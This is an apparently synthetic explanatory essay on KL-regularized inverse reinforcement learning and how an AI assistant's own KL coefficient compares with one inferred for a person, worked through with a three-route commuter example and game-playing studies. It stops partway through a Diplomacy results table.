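# How strongly an AI assistant should stay close to a person's default behaviour, given the KL coefficient inferred for that person

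## How is a person's reward inferred when they are modelled as staying close to a default?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. The answer is usually a reward function, which gives each available action a number for how good its results are for the person. An AI assistant can then use this function to act for the person or alongside them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the machine-learning work on this problem and an older literature in economics. The largest application they know of is a model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

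People don't always take the action with the highest reward, and a method that assumes they do will infer the wrong reward. Someone who drives the same route to work every morning may have compared it with the alternatives, or may never have considered them. One way to allow for this is to model the person as maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy. The default policy is the set of probabilities with which they would act from habit, before weighing rewards. A single number, the KL coefficient, sets the size of the penalty. Fitting the model to someone's behaviour yields both a reward function and a coefficient. The assistant then needs a coefficient for its own behaviour, and it isn't obvious that this should be the same as the person's. Researchers have studied parts of this question in games, reward inference and language model training, but no paper seems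 to cover all of it. Several of the results below are therefore derived from the model's formula and are not published findings.

### The model

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. Write π0 for the default policy and π for any other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far π departs from π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π0(a)]

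The sum runs over the actions a, and the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on actions that are rare under π0. It is infinite if π gives positive probability to an action that has probability zero under π0, so a person in this model never does anything they would never do by default.

The person chooses the policy that maximises expected reward minus λ_H times the divergence from π0, where λ_H is the person's KL coefficient. The solution is

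π_H(a) = π0(a) · exp(r(a)/λ_H) / Z

where r(a) is the reward of action a and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, put it back into the objective. For any policy π, expected reward minus the penalty comes to λ_H·log Z − λ_H·KL(π‖π_H). Only the second term depends on π, and the loss there shrinks to zero exactly when π equals π_H. So the person starts from habit and multiplies each habitual probability by a factor that rises with reward. With a large λ_H the factors are all close to one and habit wins. As λ_H falls towards zero the person comes to take the best action every time.

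The running example is a commuter with three actions, A, B and C (say, three routes to work), and a coefficient λ_H of 1.

| Action | Default π0 | Reward r | Person's policy π_H | log(π_H/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.507 | −0.456 |
| B | 0.15 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.544 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.234 | 1.544 |

The commuter would earn 0.25 on average by following habit alone. Acting on π_H, they earn 0.727 and incur a penalty of 0.271, which leaves 0.456. Taking C every morning would earn 2, but the default takes C only one time in twenty, so the penalty would be log 20, or about 3.0, leaving −1.0. What an assistant should do depends largely on whether that 3.0 represents a real loss to the commuter.

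When the default is uniform, π0(a) is the same for every action and drops out of the formula, leaving π_H(a) proportional to exp(β·r(a)), with β = 1/λ_H. This is the noisy-rational model, called the multinomial logit in economics. β is its rationality coefficient, and a higher β means the person's choices are less noisy. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) showed that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, amounts to this special case. Dvijotham and Todorov thought a uniform default was a bad restriction for physical systems, because an uncontrolled body moves under gravity and its own springs and dampers, and a controller can exploit that motion. They called this motion the passive dynamics and penalised the controller for departing from it, using the KL divergence. For human decisions, the default can come from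 recorded behaviour, as in *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which modelled strong players of chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy.

Most decisions come in sequences, where an action matters partly for the situations it leads to. The same formula applies, except that in each situation, or state, s, a long-run value Q(s,a) replaces the reward r(a). This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows, net of later penalties for departing from the default. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, prove this form for an agent that may also have an incomplete view of its surroundings and biased beliefs about them. Their example of a default is baseline clinical guidelines, and they treat the inverse of the coefficient as the clinician's flexibility.

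### From behaviour back to reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula round. Let π̂0 be the assistant's estimate of the default and λ̂ its estimate of the person's coefficient. The inferred reward is

r̂(a) = λ̂ · [log π_H(a) − log π̂0(a)] + a constant

An action gets a high inferred reward when the person takes it more often than they would from habit alone. In the example, the commuter takes route A most often, but A gets the lowest inferred reward because they would take it even more often from habit alone. The last column of the table shows the bracketed term, and its values are exactly one apart, like the true rewards.

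The penalty makes this inversion possible. Without it, a perfect maximiser takes the best action every time, so an observer learns almost nothing about the other actions. A reward function that gives every action the same value would explain the behaviour as well as any other. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) covers the general case of strongly convex penalties, a large family that includes the KL penalty. Any such penalty gives a unique best policy for each reward function, so a constant reward no longer explains every behaviour. The paper also gives a closed formula, built from the penalty and its gradient, for one reward that makes an expert's policy optimal. When the penalty is λ·KL(π‖π0), the formula gives λ·log(π_H/π0), the same expression as above.

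Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. The constant is harmless in a single decision, since adding the same amount to every reward changes nobody's choice. In sequences there is one free number for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer may pick any value v(s) whatever for every state and still find exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. They worked with a uniform default, but adding λ·log π0 to the reward turns the general case into theirs, and the result reads

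r(s,a) = λ · log[π_H(a|s)/π0(a|s)] + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor and s′ the next state. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and m actions a reward function has n·m entries, while a policy supplies only n·(m − 1) independent numbers. Put less formally, the observer can't tell whether the commuter likes being at the station or likes where the train goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour puts no constraint on rewards in situations the person never reaches. For an assistant this is a practical matter. Rawat and Rust point out that two reward functions which fit the same behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, and an assistant that acts is one of the things that may change it.

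More varied observation helps with this. Cao and colleagues showed that watching the person in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, usually determines the reward up to a single constant. Dvijotham and Todorov recovered a unique cost function from one environment, assuming that cost depends only on the state and that the KL divergence has a weight of exactly one. They also tested the method on data from an ordinary planner with no KL penalty. The recovered policy's cost was 6 per cent above the optimum on a small grid and 0.3 per cent above it on a large one. These results are encouraging because the model was somewhat wrong for that planner, but the method was given exact visiting frequencies, as if from an infinite sample.

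### Why behaviour does not fix the scale

All of these results take the coefficient as given. If the assistant has to infer it, the difficulty is that the policy π_H depends on reward only through r(a)/λ_H, so doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. The commuter's behaviour fits rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with a coefficient of 1, but it fits 0, 2 and 4 with a coefficient of 2 equally well, and 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with a coefficient of 0.1. The same behaviour could therefore come from a person who cares a great deal about the journey and has a strong tendency to stick to habit, or from a person who cares little and has a weak one.

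A second environment helped with the free state values, but it doesn't help here, because multiplying the rewards and the coefficient λ by the same factor multiplies all the long-run values by that factor in every environment. The result of Cao and colleagues avoids this problem only because they assume that the observer knows λ.

The assistant has to get the scale of the reward from something other than behaviour. The cleanest source is a task whose reward it already knows. If it knows that B is worth 1 more than A, it can divide that 1 by the gap between their log ratios, which is also 1, to get λ_H = 1, and then calculate the reward of C. Games are natural candidates. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers that set the server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The study used this known reward to recover the servers' beliefs about where to serve,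 but an assistant can use a known reward to determine a coefficient in the same way.

Jarrett and colleagues' inverse decision modelling splits a decision-maker's parameters into those the investigator fixes as a standard and those the investigator infers. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward, but they suggest fixing it and inferring how flexibly, or with how much bias, the person pursues it. In a simulated diagnosis task, they fixed the reward at −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. From a thousand simulated trajectories, they could tell apart agents with coefficients of 0.00001, 0.5 and 10. This test was fairly easy, since the simulated agents followed the same model that the method fitted, and the default was uniform.

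The harder step is applying the coefficient to a task whose reward the assistant does not know. A tennis player's coefficient on court, under time pressure and after years of practice, may be a poor predictor of their coefficient when choosing a pension.

A prior can also settle the scale. If an assistant starts with a probability distribution over plausible rewards and coefficients, it will end with a definite estimate of each. But the data contain no information about the scale, so that part of the estimate comes from the prior, however long the assistant watches. Many methods implicitly use a cruder version of this approach. Cao and colleagues note that maximum-entropy methods in effect set λ to 1.

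Alternatively, the assistant can ask the commuter how much they would pay to have C's journey instead of A's. If they say £3, the reward gap between the two routes is £3. The routes' log ratios differ by 2, so the coefficient is £1.50. This method is only as accurate as people's answers about what they would really give up.

### What the coefficient may stand for

Even with a well-scaled estimate of a person's KL coefficient, the assistant doesn't know why the person stays near the default. Jarrett and colleagues call their parameters an "as-if" description of behaviour, not a claim about what goes on in a clinician's head. That is enough to describe people but not to decide how to act on their behalf, because at least four different causes could produce the same estimate, and they would call for different coefficients for the assistant.

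λ_H may reflect how much effort it takes the person to think. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure in which the person draws a candidate action from the default and accepts it with probability exp((r − r*)/λ), where r is the action's reward and r* is the best reward they could hope for. If they reject it, they draw again. The action they finally accept follows the formula for π_H exactly. For the commuter, with r* equal to 2, this takes 4.7 draws on average; with half the coefficient, it would take 11.8. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to 1/λ, while each further increase added less reward. On this reading, the penalty is not part of what the person wants from the result, and they would have chosen better with more time. A computer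 can also examine candidates in parallel, so an assistant that needs less effort to think than the person does has a reason to use a smaller coefficient.

When a person stays close to their default out of habit, the effort lies in acting differently. *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2002) derives a family of choice models, including the logit, from a decision-maker who must make an effort to bring about any outcome they want, and who subtracts that effort from what they gain. The right coefficient for an assistant depends on who makes the effort. If the assistant books the train and the person only has to turn up, most of the person's effort may be gone, and a smaller coefficient makes sense. If the person has to live with a new routine every morning, the effort remains, and the assistant should keep the coefficient close to λ_H.

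Rawat and Rust are sceptical that people care about the randomness of their own behaviour. In the structural econometrics tradition they describe, a person always takes the best action, and their choices look random only because they see parts of the reward that the observer does not. Under standard assumptions about those unseen parts, the choice probabilities are the same as in the noisy-rational model. A person who seems to care little about reward, or to cling to habit, may therefore be acting cautiously because of something the assistant doesn't know.

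Suppose route C floods on half of all mornings, when its reward falls to −4, and the commuter can see the river. An observer who assumes C has its usual reward of 2 every day, and fits only the coefficient, infers about 1.46 when the true value is 1. An assistant that followed the inferred reward and always took C would average −1, while the commuter averages 0.53. Until the assistant can also see the river, it has reason to stay at least as close to the default as the commuter does.

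The last possibility is that the coefficient reflects only how badly the model fits, and nothing about the person. Error in the model tends to distort whichever parameter is free to vary. Jarrett and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated clinicians who both diagnosed too early, one from over-reacting to test results and one from needing too little evidence before stopping. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a right one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which could adjust only the reward, put the ratio at 2.7 for the first clinician and 2.6 for the second, so the estimates were wrong and too similar to distinguish the two. Had the reward been fixed and the coefficient free, the error would presumably have distorted the coefficient instead. A large λ̂ of this sort is a reason to doubt r̂, rather than a preference to respect or a handicap to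 correct, and it suggests that the assistant's coefficient should depend on how far the assistant can trust the inferred reward.

Behaviour in one setting won't distinguish between these readings, and most people probably fit a mixture of them. If λ̂ falls when the person has more time, that favours the effort of thinking as the explanation. Hidden knowledge is more likely if the person's departures from habit turn out to correlate with something the assistant had not observed.

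### The assistant's own coefficient

Let λ_A be the coefficient the assistant uses when it acts on the inferred reward. Its policy has the same form as the person's:

π_A(a) proportional to π̂0(a) · exp(r̂(a)/λ_A)

Within the model, λ̂ affects what the assistant does only through the ratio k = λ̂/λ_A. This is because the inferred reward r̂ is λ̂ times a log ratio fixed by the person's behaviour, so r̂/λ_A is k times that log ratio. An assistant therefore avoids the scale problem if it sets λ_A as a multiple of λ̂, but not if it sets λ_A in absolute terms. With λ_A held at 1, for example, changing the estimate λ̂ from 1 to 2 doubles k, although nothing about the person has changed. The scale also matters when the assistant has to weigh r̂ against something outside the model, such as money or another person's reward.

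Under the matching rule, the assistant adopts the person's coefficient, so λ_A = λ̂ and k = 1. Under the weakening rule, it uses a smaller coefficient, so k is greater than 1 and the inferred reward can move the assistant further from the default than the person goes. Under the confidence rule, the assistant uses a larger λ_A when the evidence for the inferred reward is weaker, so k can fall below 1, in which case the assistant stays closer to the default than the person does.

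## What does an assistant do if it matches the person's coefficient?

An assistant that matches the coefficient it inferred for a person takes each action with the same probability as the person in the task where it watched them. This is true even if its estimates of the coefficient and the default policy are both badly wrong. The algebra that shows this also gives the assistant's behaviour for every other coefficient.

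### The formula in k

Apart from a constant, the exponent r̂(a)/λ_A in the assistant's policy is k times the log ratio of π_H(a) to π̂0(a). The exponential cancels the logarithm, and the constant disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves

π_A(a) proportional to π̂0(a) · [π_H(a)/π̂0(a)]^k = π_H(a)^k · π̂0(a)^(1−k)

When k is 0 the assistant follows the estimated default, and when k is 1 the default drops out and only π_H remains. Values in between give a blend of the two policies. Above 1 the exponent on the default is negative, so the assistant goes further than the person in whatever direction the person departed from habit. For the commuter, with the default estimated correctly, the formula gives:

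| k | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (habit) | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.676 | 0.209 | 0.115 | 0.44 |
| 1 (matching) | 0.507 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.239 | 0.589 | 1.42 |

The formula contains no reward function, so in the original task the assistant needs only the person's policy and an estimate of their default. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived an equivalent result for language models. They started with a reference model and a second model trained to earn reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the reference. They proved that training with any other coefficient would give a geometric mixture of the two models, with a weight that corresponds to k. A developer can therefore train once and try other coefficients by mixing the two models' outputs.

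Liu and colleagues tried weights as high as 10, where the text in one example began to lose coherence. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same mixture to diffusion models, reports that weights between 0 and 1 were the most stable.

Liu and colleagues mix the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which only approximates the mixture over whole responses. The same caution applies to any sequence of decisions, because an action's long-run value depends on what the assistant does afterwards, which changes with λ_A. The approximation is exact when k is 1.

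### Why the errors cancel

Neither λ̂ nor π̂0 affects what a matching assistant does, so it can be wrong about both and still act the same way. Suppose it believes that the commuter's default is uniform and their coefficient is 3, when the coefficient is really 1. With the reward of A set to zero, it infers rewards of 0, −2.02 and −2.32 for A, B and C. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the assistant has the order backwards. Because it assumes a uniform default, it can't attribute the commuter's frequent use of A to habit, and it concludes that they like A best.

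The assistant now acts on these rewards with a coefficient of 3 and a uniform default. Dividing the rewards by 3 and taking exponentials gives 1, 0.510 and 0.462. Dividing these by their total, 1.971, gives probabilities of 0.507, 0.259 and 0.234, the same as the commuter's. They match because the assistant divided by the wrong default and multiplied by 3 when it inferred the rewards, then reversed both steps when it acted.

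Jeon and colleagues proved the corresponding result for sequences of decisions. If the assistant uses the reward from their formula and the same penalty as the person, maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimising a discounted sum of divergences between its policy and the person's. Each divergence is zero only where the two policies agree, so the person's policy is the unique solution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains the same cancellation in a theoretical model of post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model already trained on a large body of data. Its reward measures how far the reference model underweights each output relative to a target distribution, and optimising that reward with the matching penalty reproduces the target exactly.

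Because of this cancellation, a developer who tested a matching assistant by comparing its choices with the commuter's on the same routes would find perfect agreement even though the inferred reward is backwards. This agreement is no evidence that the assistant has inferred the person's reward correctly. If the developer later moved k away from 1, the error in the default would begin to affect the assistant's choices.

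### What the cancellation depends on

The assistant has to use the same estimated default when it infers the reward and when it acts. A developer could easily break this rule by inferring rewards with a maximum-entropy method, which assumes a uniform default, and then penalising the assistant for departing from a policy fitted to the commuter's recorded behaviour. The assistant would then count the commuter's habit twice, once as a liking for A and once as a default. Even if the fitted policy is the commuter's true default, the assistant will take A on 89 per cent of mornings and earn 0.14 on average, less than the 0.25 that the commuter would earn from habit alone.

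The assistant's model of reward must also be flexible enough to fit the behaviour. Suppose that C saves twice as much time as B, and that the assistant correctly assumes the commuter's reward is proportional to time saved. With the correct default, the assistant still copies the commuter exactly. With a uniform default, its best fit is that the commuter slightly dislikes saving time, and its probabilities are 0.479, 0.314 and 0.206. These are close to the commuter's probabilities but not the same, because the model has only one number to adjust and can't compensate for the wrong default. An error in λ̂ still cancels, because the assistant fits only the ratio of reward to coefficient.

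The algebra also takes π_H as known, but a real assistant has to estimate it from limited observations. If it watches for ten mornings, there is a 7 per cent chance it never sees the commuter take C. The formula would then give C a reward of minus infinity, and the assistant would never take it. A prior that pulls the rewards towards zero prevents this, but when data are scarce it also keeps the assistant near its estimated default, so errors in that default persist.

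Finally, the task has to be the same. If it is, the assistant gains nothing by inferring a reward, because behavioural cloning (training a policy to predict and copy recorded human actions) would have produced the same behaviour with less work.

### When the task changes

After some changes, the matching assistant still acts the same way a clone would. If route C closes, the assistant divides C's share between A and B in proportion to how often the commuter already takes them, and a clone that ruled out C would do the same.

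Matching and copying lead to different behaviour when an action has new consequences. Suppose a slow bus replaces the train on route C, making the journey no better than A. The clone still takes C on 23 per cent of mornings. A matching assistant with the correct default cuts C to 4 per cent, as the commuter would on hearing the news, because it attaches the reward to the kind of journey rather than the name of the route. The main advantage of matching is that it can apply the person's way of deciding to situations where nobody has recorded their behaviour.

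The errors no longer cancel. The assistant that assumed a uniform default infers that the commuter likes type A journeys best. When service C worsens and becomes a type A journey, the assistant increases its use of C from 23 to 40 per cent.

An error in λ̂ also matters when the assistant must combine the inferred reward with a quantity it already knows. Suppose the fare on C rises by an amount worth 1 unit of reward to the commuter. An assistant with the correct default but a λ̂ of 3 has inferred rewards of 0, 3 and 6, so a loss of 1 is small by comparison. It would take C on 18 per cent of mornings, while the commuter would take it on 10 per cent.

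*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that come close to comparing matching and copying directly. The simulated expert followed the noisy-rational model, and the reward-learning methods were given the expert's coefficient and used the same one. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, copying did about as well as reward learning.

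They then tested each method in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, and recorded its largest loss relative to the expert, in hundredths of a unit of reward. The largest loss was 15.1 for a clone from a single environment, 18.2 for a reward learned from a single environment, and about 3 for rewards learned from ten varied environments.

Learning a reward explains only part of that last result. An imitation method that also drew on varied environments lost 4.9, so much of the improvement came from seeing the expert in more settings. The gap was wider with a less even mix of training environments, where the best reward learner lost 12.6 and the same imitation method lost 24.5. The environments were small, with 20 states and five actions, and the expert fitted the assumed model exactly. People won't fit it exactly, so the reward learners probably look better here than they would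 with people.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of why one reward can transfer so badly. There are two states and the person prefers one, but in the environments where the assistant watches, their actions barely affect which one they end up in. They therefore behave almost the same whichever state they prefer, and a reward that is the exact opposite of the true one fits their behaviour nearly perfectly. In a new environment where it is possible to stay in the preferred state, an assistant with the reversed reward tends to leave it.

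This can happen even when the two observed environments differ enough to identify the reward in theory, because the difference is too slight to show up in a finite sample. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in one environment carries over to small changes in how that environment works, and that a reward learned in two sufficiently different environments carries over to any other. An assistant that has watched someone in only one setting therefore has some justification for matching their coefficient when conditions change slightly, but much less when they change a lot.

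### Matching in chess and Go

An assistant can also go beyond copying a person by planning further ahead than a copy does, and the best evidence on this comes from board games. Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a family of chess networks trained to predict human moves. Each network learned from about 10 million games on the website Lichess between players in a narrow rating band, and it picks a move without working through what might follow. The strongest version, trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999, appears to play below their level.

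Jacob and colleagues used Maia's move probabilities as the default and added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. A constant controls how strongly the default guides the search. Other researchers had already shown that the search approximately maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty. For a search of fixed length, a larger constant means a larger KL coefficient. The penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one in this model, so the formula in k applies only loosely. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical for their purposes.

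They let the search examine 50 continuations per move and measured how often its preferred move was the one the human had played. They also played 1,000 games at each setting against Maia alone, counting a draw as half a win. For the network that learned from players rated 1900, the results were:

| Search constant | Human moves predicted | Win rate against Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – |
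| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% |

The constant that predicts people best is in effect an estimate of their coefficient, so an assistant that plays with it is following the matching rule. Here the constant is 2. With that setting, the program predicts human moves better than a pure imitator does and wins 88 per cent of its games against that imitator. The gain in prediction is small, at 1.1 percentage points, but the standard error is only about 0.1. The search improved both the program's single best guess and the probabilities it assigned to the moves people actually played. In Go, with a network that learned from professional games, the best setting raised accuracy from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent, and the program won 87.6 per cent of its games.

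The best setting varied with the player. For players rated 1100 and 1500, the best was a constant of 5, with gains of only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Search also helped more when people had longer to think. For the 1900 group, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games with fifteen seconds added per move, although the second figure comes from far fewer games. One would expect these patterns if the coefficient partly reflects the effort of thinking. They also suggest that an assistant should not apply a coefficient estimated from hurried decisions to slow ones.

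A matching assistant can beat Maia, even though matching is supposed to amount to copying, because Maia is an imperfect copy of the players. It learned from moves that people made after thinking, but it can't reproduce all of that thinking in a single step. Search supplies some of what is missing. The 88 per cent win rate is against a weakened imitation of the players, so it doesn't show that the program would beat the players themselves.

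In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested their chess program, Allie, against people. Allie learned from 91 million games. Several versions of it and, for comparison, Maia played a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version of Allie searched for longer in positions where it predicted that a human would stop to think. In the approximation Jacob and colleagues use, a longer search means a smaller KL coefficient, so this version in effect departed further from its default when a person would probably do the same.

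Search raised Allie's accuracy in predicting human moves only slightly, from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent overall, though it helped with players rated 2300 and above. It affected strength much more. The average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' was 127 rating points without search and 49 with the adaptive search. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 with it. On this evidence, a program that matches its search to how much its opponent thinks plays at about the opponent's level.

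In all of these experiments, the underlying reward was the result of the game. The programs had to learn how promising each position was, but nobody had to infer whether the players wanted to win. The results support matching as a way to predict people and play at their level, but they don't show how well it works when the assistant has to infer the reward. Jacob and colleagues' agents for Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, which are more relevant to the weakening rule, also used known rewards.

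### Is matching a good rule?

The value of matching depends mostly on what the person's coefficient stands for. If the penalty is a real burden on the commuter, because they dislike unfamiliar routes or taking them requires effort, then matching is the best rule available. The commuter's own policy earns 0.456 after the penalty, and no other policy earns more. An assistant with k = 2 would earn 1.42 in reward but incur a penalty of 1.30, leaving the commuter with 0.12, which is less than the 0.25 they would get by never departing from habit.

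If the penalty is only the effort of thinking, matching looks much worse, because the assistant adopts a limit that only the commuter had. It saves the commuter that effort, worth 0.271, but their journeys are no better than before and still earn an average of 0.727, whereas always taking C would earn 2.

An assistant that matches a person's coefficient also copies their mistakes. Players who gave feedback on Allie often mentioned its late-game blunders. The program may be partly at fault, but a faithful model of a player who blunders will blunder too. Such blunders are acceptable in a practice opponent, which is what Zhang and colleagues set out to build, but would be a serious defect in a chess coach.

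Predictability is one reason to match the person's coefficient. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the conventions human drivers expect, even if it has worked out a different solution. Someone who hands over part of their routine to an assistant also benefits from being able to predict what it will do. The cancellation of errors also helps, because in familiar situations the assistant behaves as expected even if it is wrong about what the person wants.

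Matching also preserves some of the person's caution, including caution that the assistant doesn't understand. In the version of the example where route C floods on half of all mornings and only the commuter can see the river, an assistant that copies their average behaviour takes C on 12 per cent of mornings and earns 0.18. This is far better than the −1 it would get by always taking C, and a little better than the 0.10 from habit alone. But the commuter earns 0.53, because they avoid C on the mornings when it floods, while the assistant can't see the river and so avoids C equally often on wet and dry mornings.

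## What does an assistant gain by regularising less than the person does?

Matching leaves the commuter's journeys no better than before, but the weakening rule, with k above 1, can improve them. In machine learning, regularising means adding a penalty that keeps a solution near a starting point, here the default policy. An assistant that uses the weakening rule regularises less than the commuter does. This always raises the commuter's average reward if the inferred reward is right, but if it is wrong, the average may rise for a while and then fall.

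### When the inferred reward is right

With the correct default and the correct reward, the average is 0.727 at k = 1, 1.416 at k = 2 and 1.938 at k = 4, against a maximum of 2. The rate of increase follows from the formula for the assistant's policy. A small increase in k changes each action's probability in proportion to the gap between its inferred reward and the current average:

dπ_A(a)/dk = π_A(a) · [r̂(a) − E(r̂)] / λ̂

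Here E is the average under the assistant's current policy. Multiplying both sides by the true reward r(a) and adding up over the actions gives

dE(r)/dk = Cov(r, r̂) / λ̂

The covariance, Cov, is positive when actions with a higher inferred reward also tend to have a higher true reward. If the inferred reward is correct, the covariance equals the variance of the reward, and the rate is Var(r)/λ_H. A variance is never negative, so a smaller coefficient never lowers the average reward. The rate reaches zero only when all the actions the assistant still takes are equally good.

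For the commuter, the rate is 0.67 at k = 1, peaks at 0.73 when k is about 1.4, and falls to 0.07 by k = 4. Most of the benefit therefore comes early. Raising k from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the average reward, raising it from 2 to 4 adds 0.52, and all further increases together add only 0.06.

The divergence from the default also grows, at a rate of k·Var(r̂)/λ̂². Dividing the reward's growth rate by this rate shows that, with a correct reward, each further unit of divergence adds λ_H/k units of reward, which equals λ_A. An assistant with a coefficient of 0.25 therefore keeps moving away from the default until another unit of divergence would add less than 0.25 units of reward.

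This suggests how far the assistant should weaken the penalty when part of it is a real burden on the commuter. Suppose a share c of the penalty remains when the assistant acts, and the rest was the effort of thinking or arranging, which the assistant takes over. The commuter then gets the reward minus c·λ_H times the divergence. The best policy for them has a coefficient of c·λ_H, so k should be 1/c. If half the penalty remains, k = 2 leaves the commuter with 0.77, while k = 1 and k = 4 both leave them with 0.59. If all of it remains, the assistant should match the commuter's coefficient, and if none does, it should always take C. The commuter's choices of route don't reveal c.

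### Where the gain ends

Suppose again that the slow bus replaces the train on route C, but this time nobody tells the assistant. The true rewards are now 0, 1 and 0, while the assistant still uses 0, 1 and 2.

| k | Divergence from default | Average reward the assistant expects | Average reward with the bus on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (habit) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 1 (matching) | 0.271 | 0.727 | 0.259 |
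| 1.39 | 0.598 | 1.000 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 1.298 | 1.416 | 0.239 |
| 4 | 2.689 | 1.938 | 0.052 |
| No limit (always C) | 2.996 | 2.000 | 0 |

Weakening the regularisation helps at first, even though the assistant is wrong about C, because it also moves the commuter from A to B, which is better. In this example the covariance equals the probability of B times (1 − E(r̂)), so it reaches zero when the assistant expects an average reward of 1. Past that point the assistant mostly moves the commuter from B to C. By k = 4 the commuter is worse off than if they had followed habit, while the assistant expects an average reward of 1.938. The assistant can't detect the harm from its own forecast, because the expected reward rises with k whether or not the inferred reward is right.

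Weakening the regularisation stops helping when the covariance between the true and the inferred reward, under the assistant's current policy, reaches zero. This can happen because the inferred reward is accurate for the actions the commuter usually takes but inaccurate for the rarer ones that the assistant favours when k is high. The covariance may become positive again as k rises further, so the first peak in expected true reward isn't necessarily the highest. If the assistant weakens the regularisation without limit, it ends up always taking the action with the highest inferred reward. This is the best outcome if that action also has the highest true reward, however wrong the other inferred rewards are.

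Uncertainty alone doesn't produce a peak. Suppose the inferred reward of each action is the correct average of its possible true rewards, given everything the assistant has observed. The covariance, averaged over those possibilities, then equals the variance of the inferred reward, so weakening the regularisation helps on average however little the assistant knows. An assistant that thought the bus as likely as the train would give C a reward of 1 and have no reason to prefer C to B. The commuter in the table loses out because the assistant is confident and wrong. An assistant can't easily tell when it is making this mistake, which is one reason to add a penalty for uncertainty. An error in the estimated default can cause the same loss, since it also makes the inferred reward wrong.

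### A Diplomacy program with two coefficients

Game-playing programs already use one coefficient to model people and another to choose their own moves. The clearest case is Diplodocus, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A player can rarely get far without support from others. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

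Diplodocus's default comes from a network trained to imitate people in about 46,000 online games. On each turn it considers up to 30 likely actions for every player and works out, over many rounds, what each player would do if maximising their score minus a KL penalty. In each round it draws every player's coefficient at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then chooses its own action with a coefficient of 0.0001, so k is 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the coefficient of the player it is compared with.

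A player who settles on an action that people take one time in a thousand incurs a penalty of 0.69 with a coefficient of 0.1, but only 0.0007 with a coefficient of 0.0001. For comparison, scores run from 0 to 1. On the first turn, Diplodocus uses a coefficient of 0.01 for itself and higher ones for the other players, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

Bakhtin and colleagues use two coefficients because a good model of how other players behave is not a good guide to one's own play. A program that cooperates with people should play close to the best response to what they are likely to do. The calculation assumes that the other players don't know the program uses a smaller coefficient, so they still expect it to behave like one of them.

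They trained two versions by self-play and entered both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. For comparison, the tournament also included BRBot, which learned the best response to the imitation network with no penalty on its own moves, and DORA, which learned entirely by self-play, without human data. Each program played 50 games. An even share of the score would be 14.3 per cent, and the margins in the table are one standard error.

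| Program | Coefficients during training | Score against people | Score against other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 0.01 or 0.1 for every player | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 or 0.1 for every player | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 0 for itself, close to infinite for the others | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
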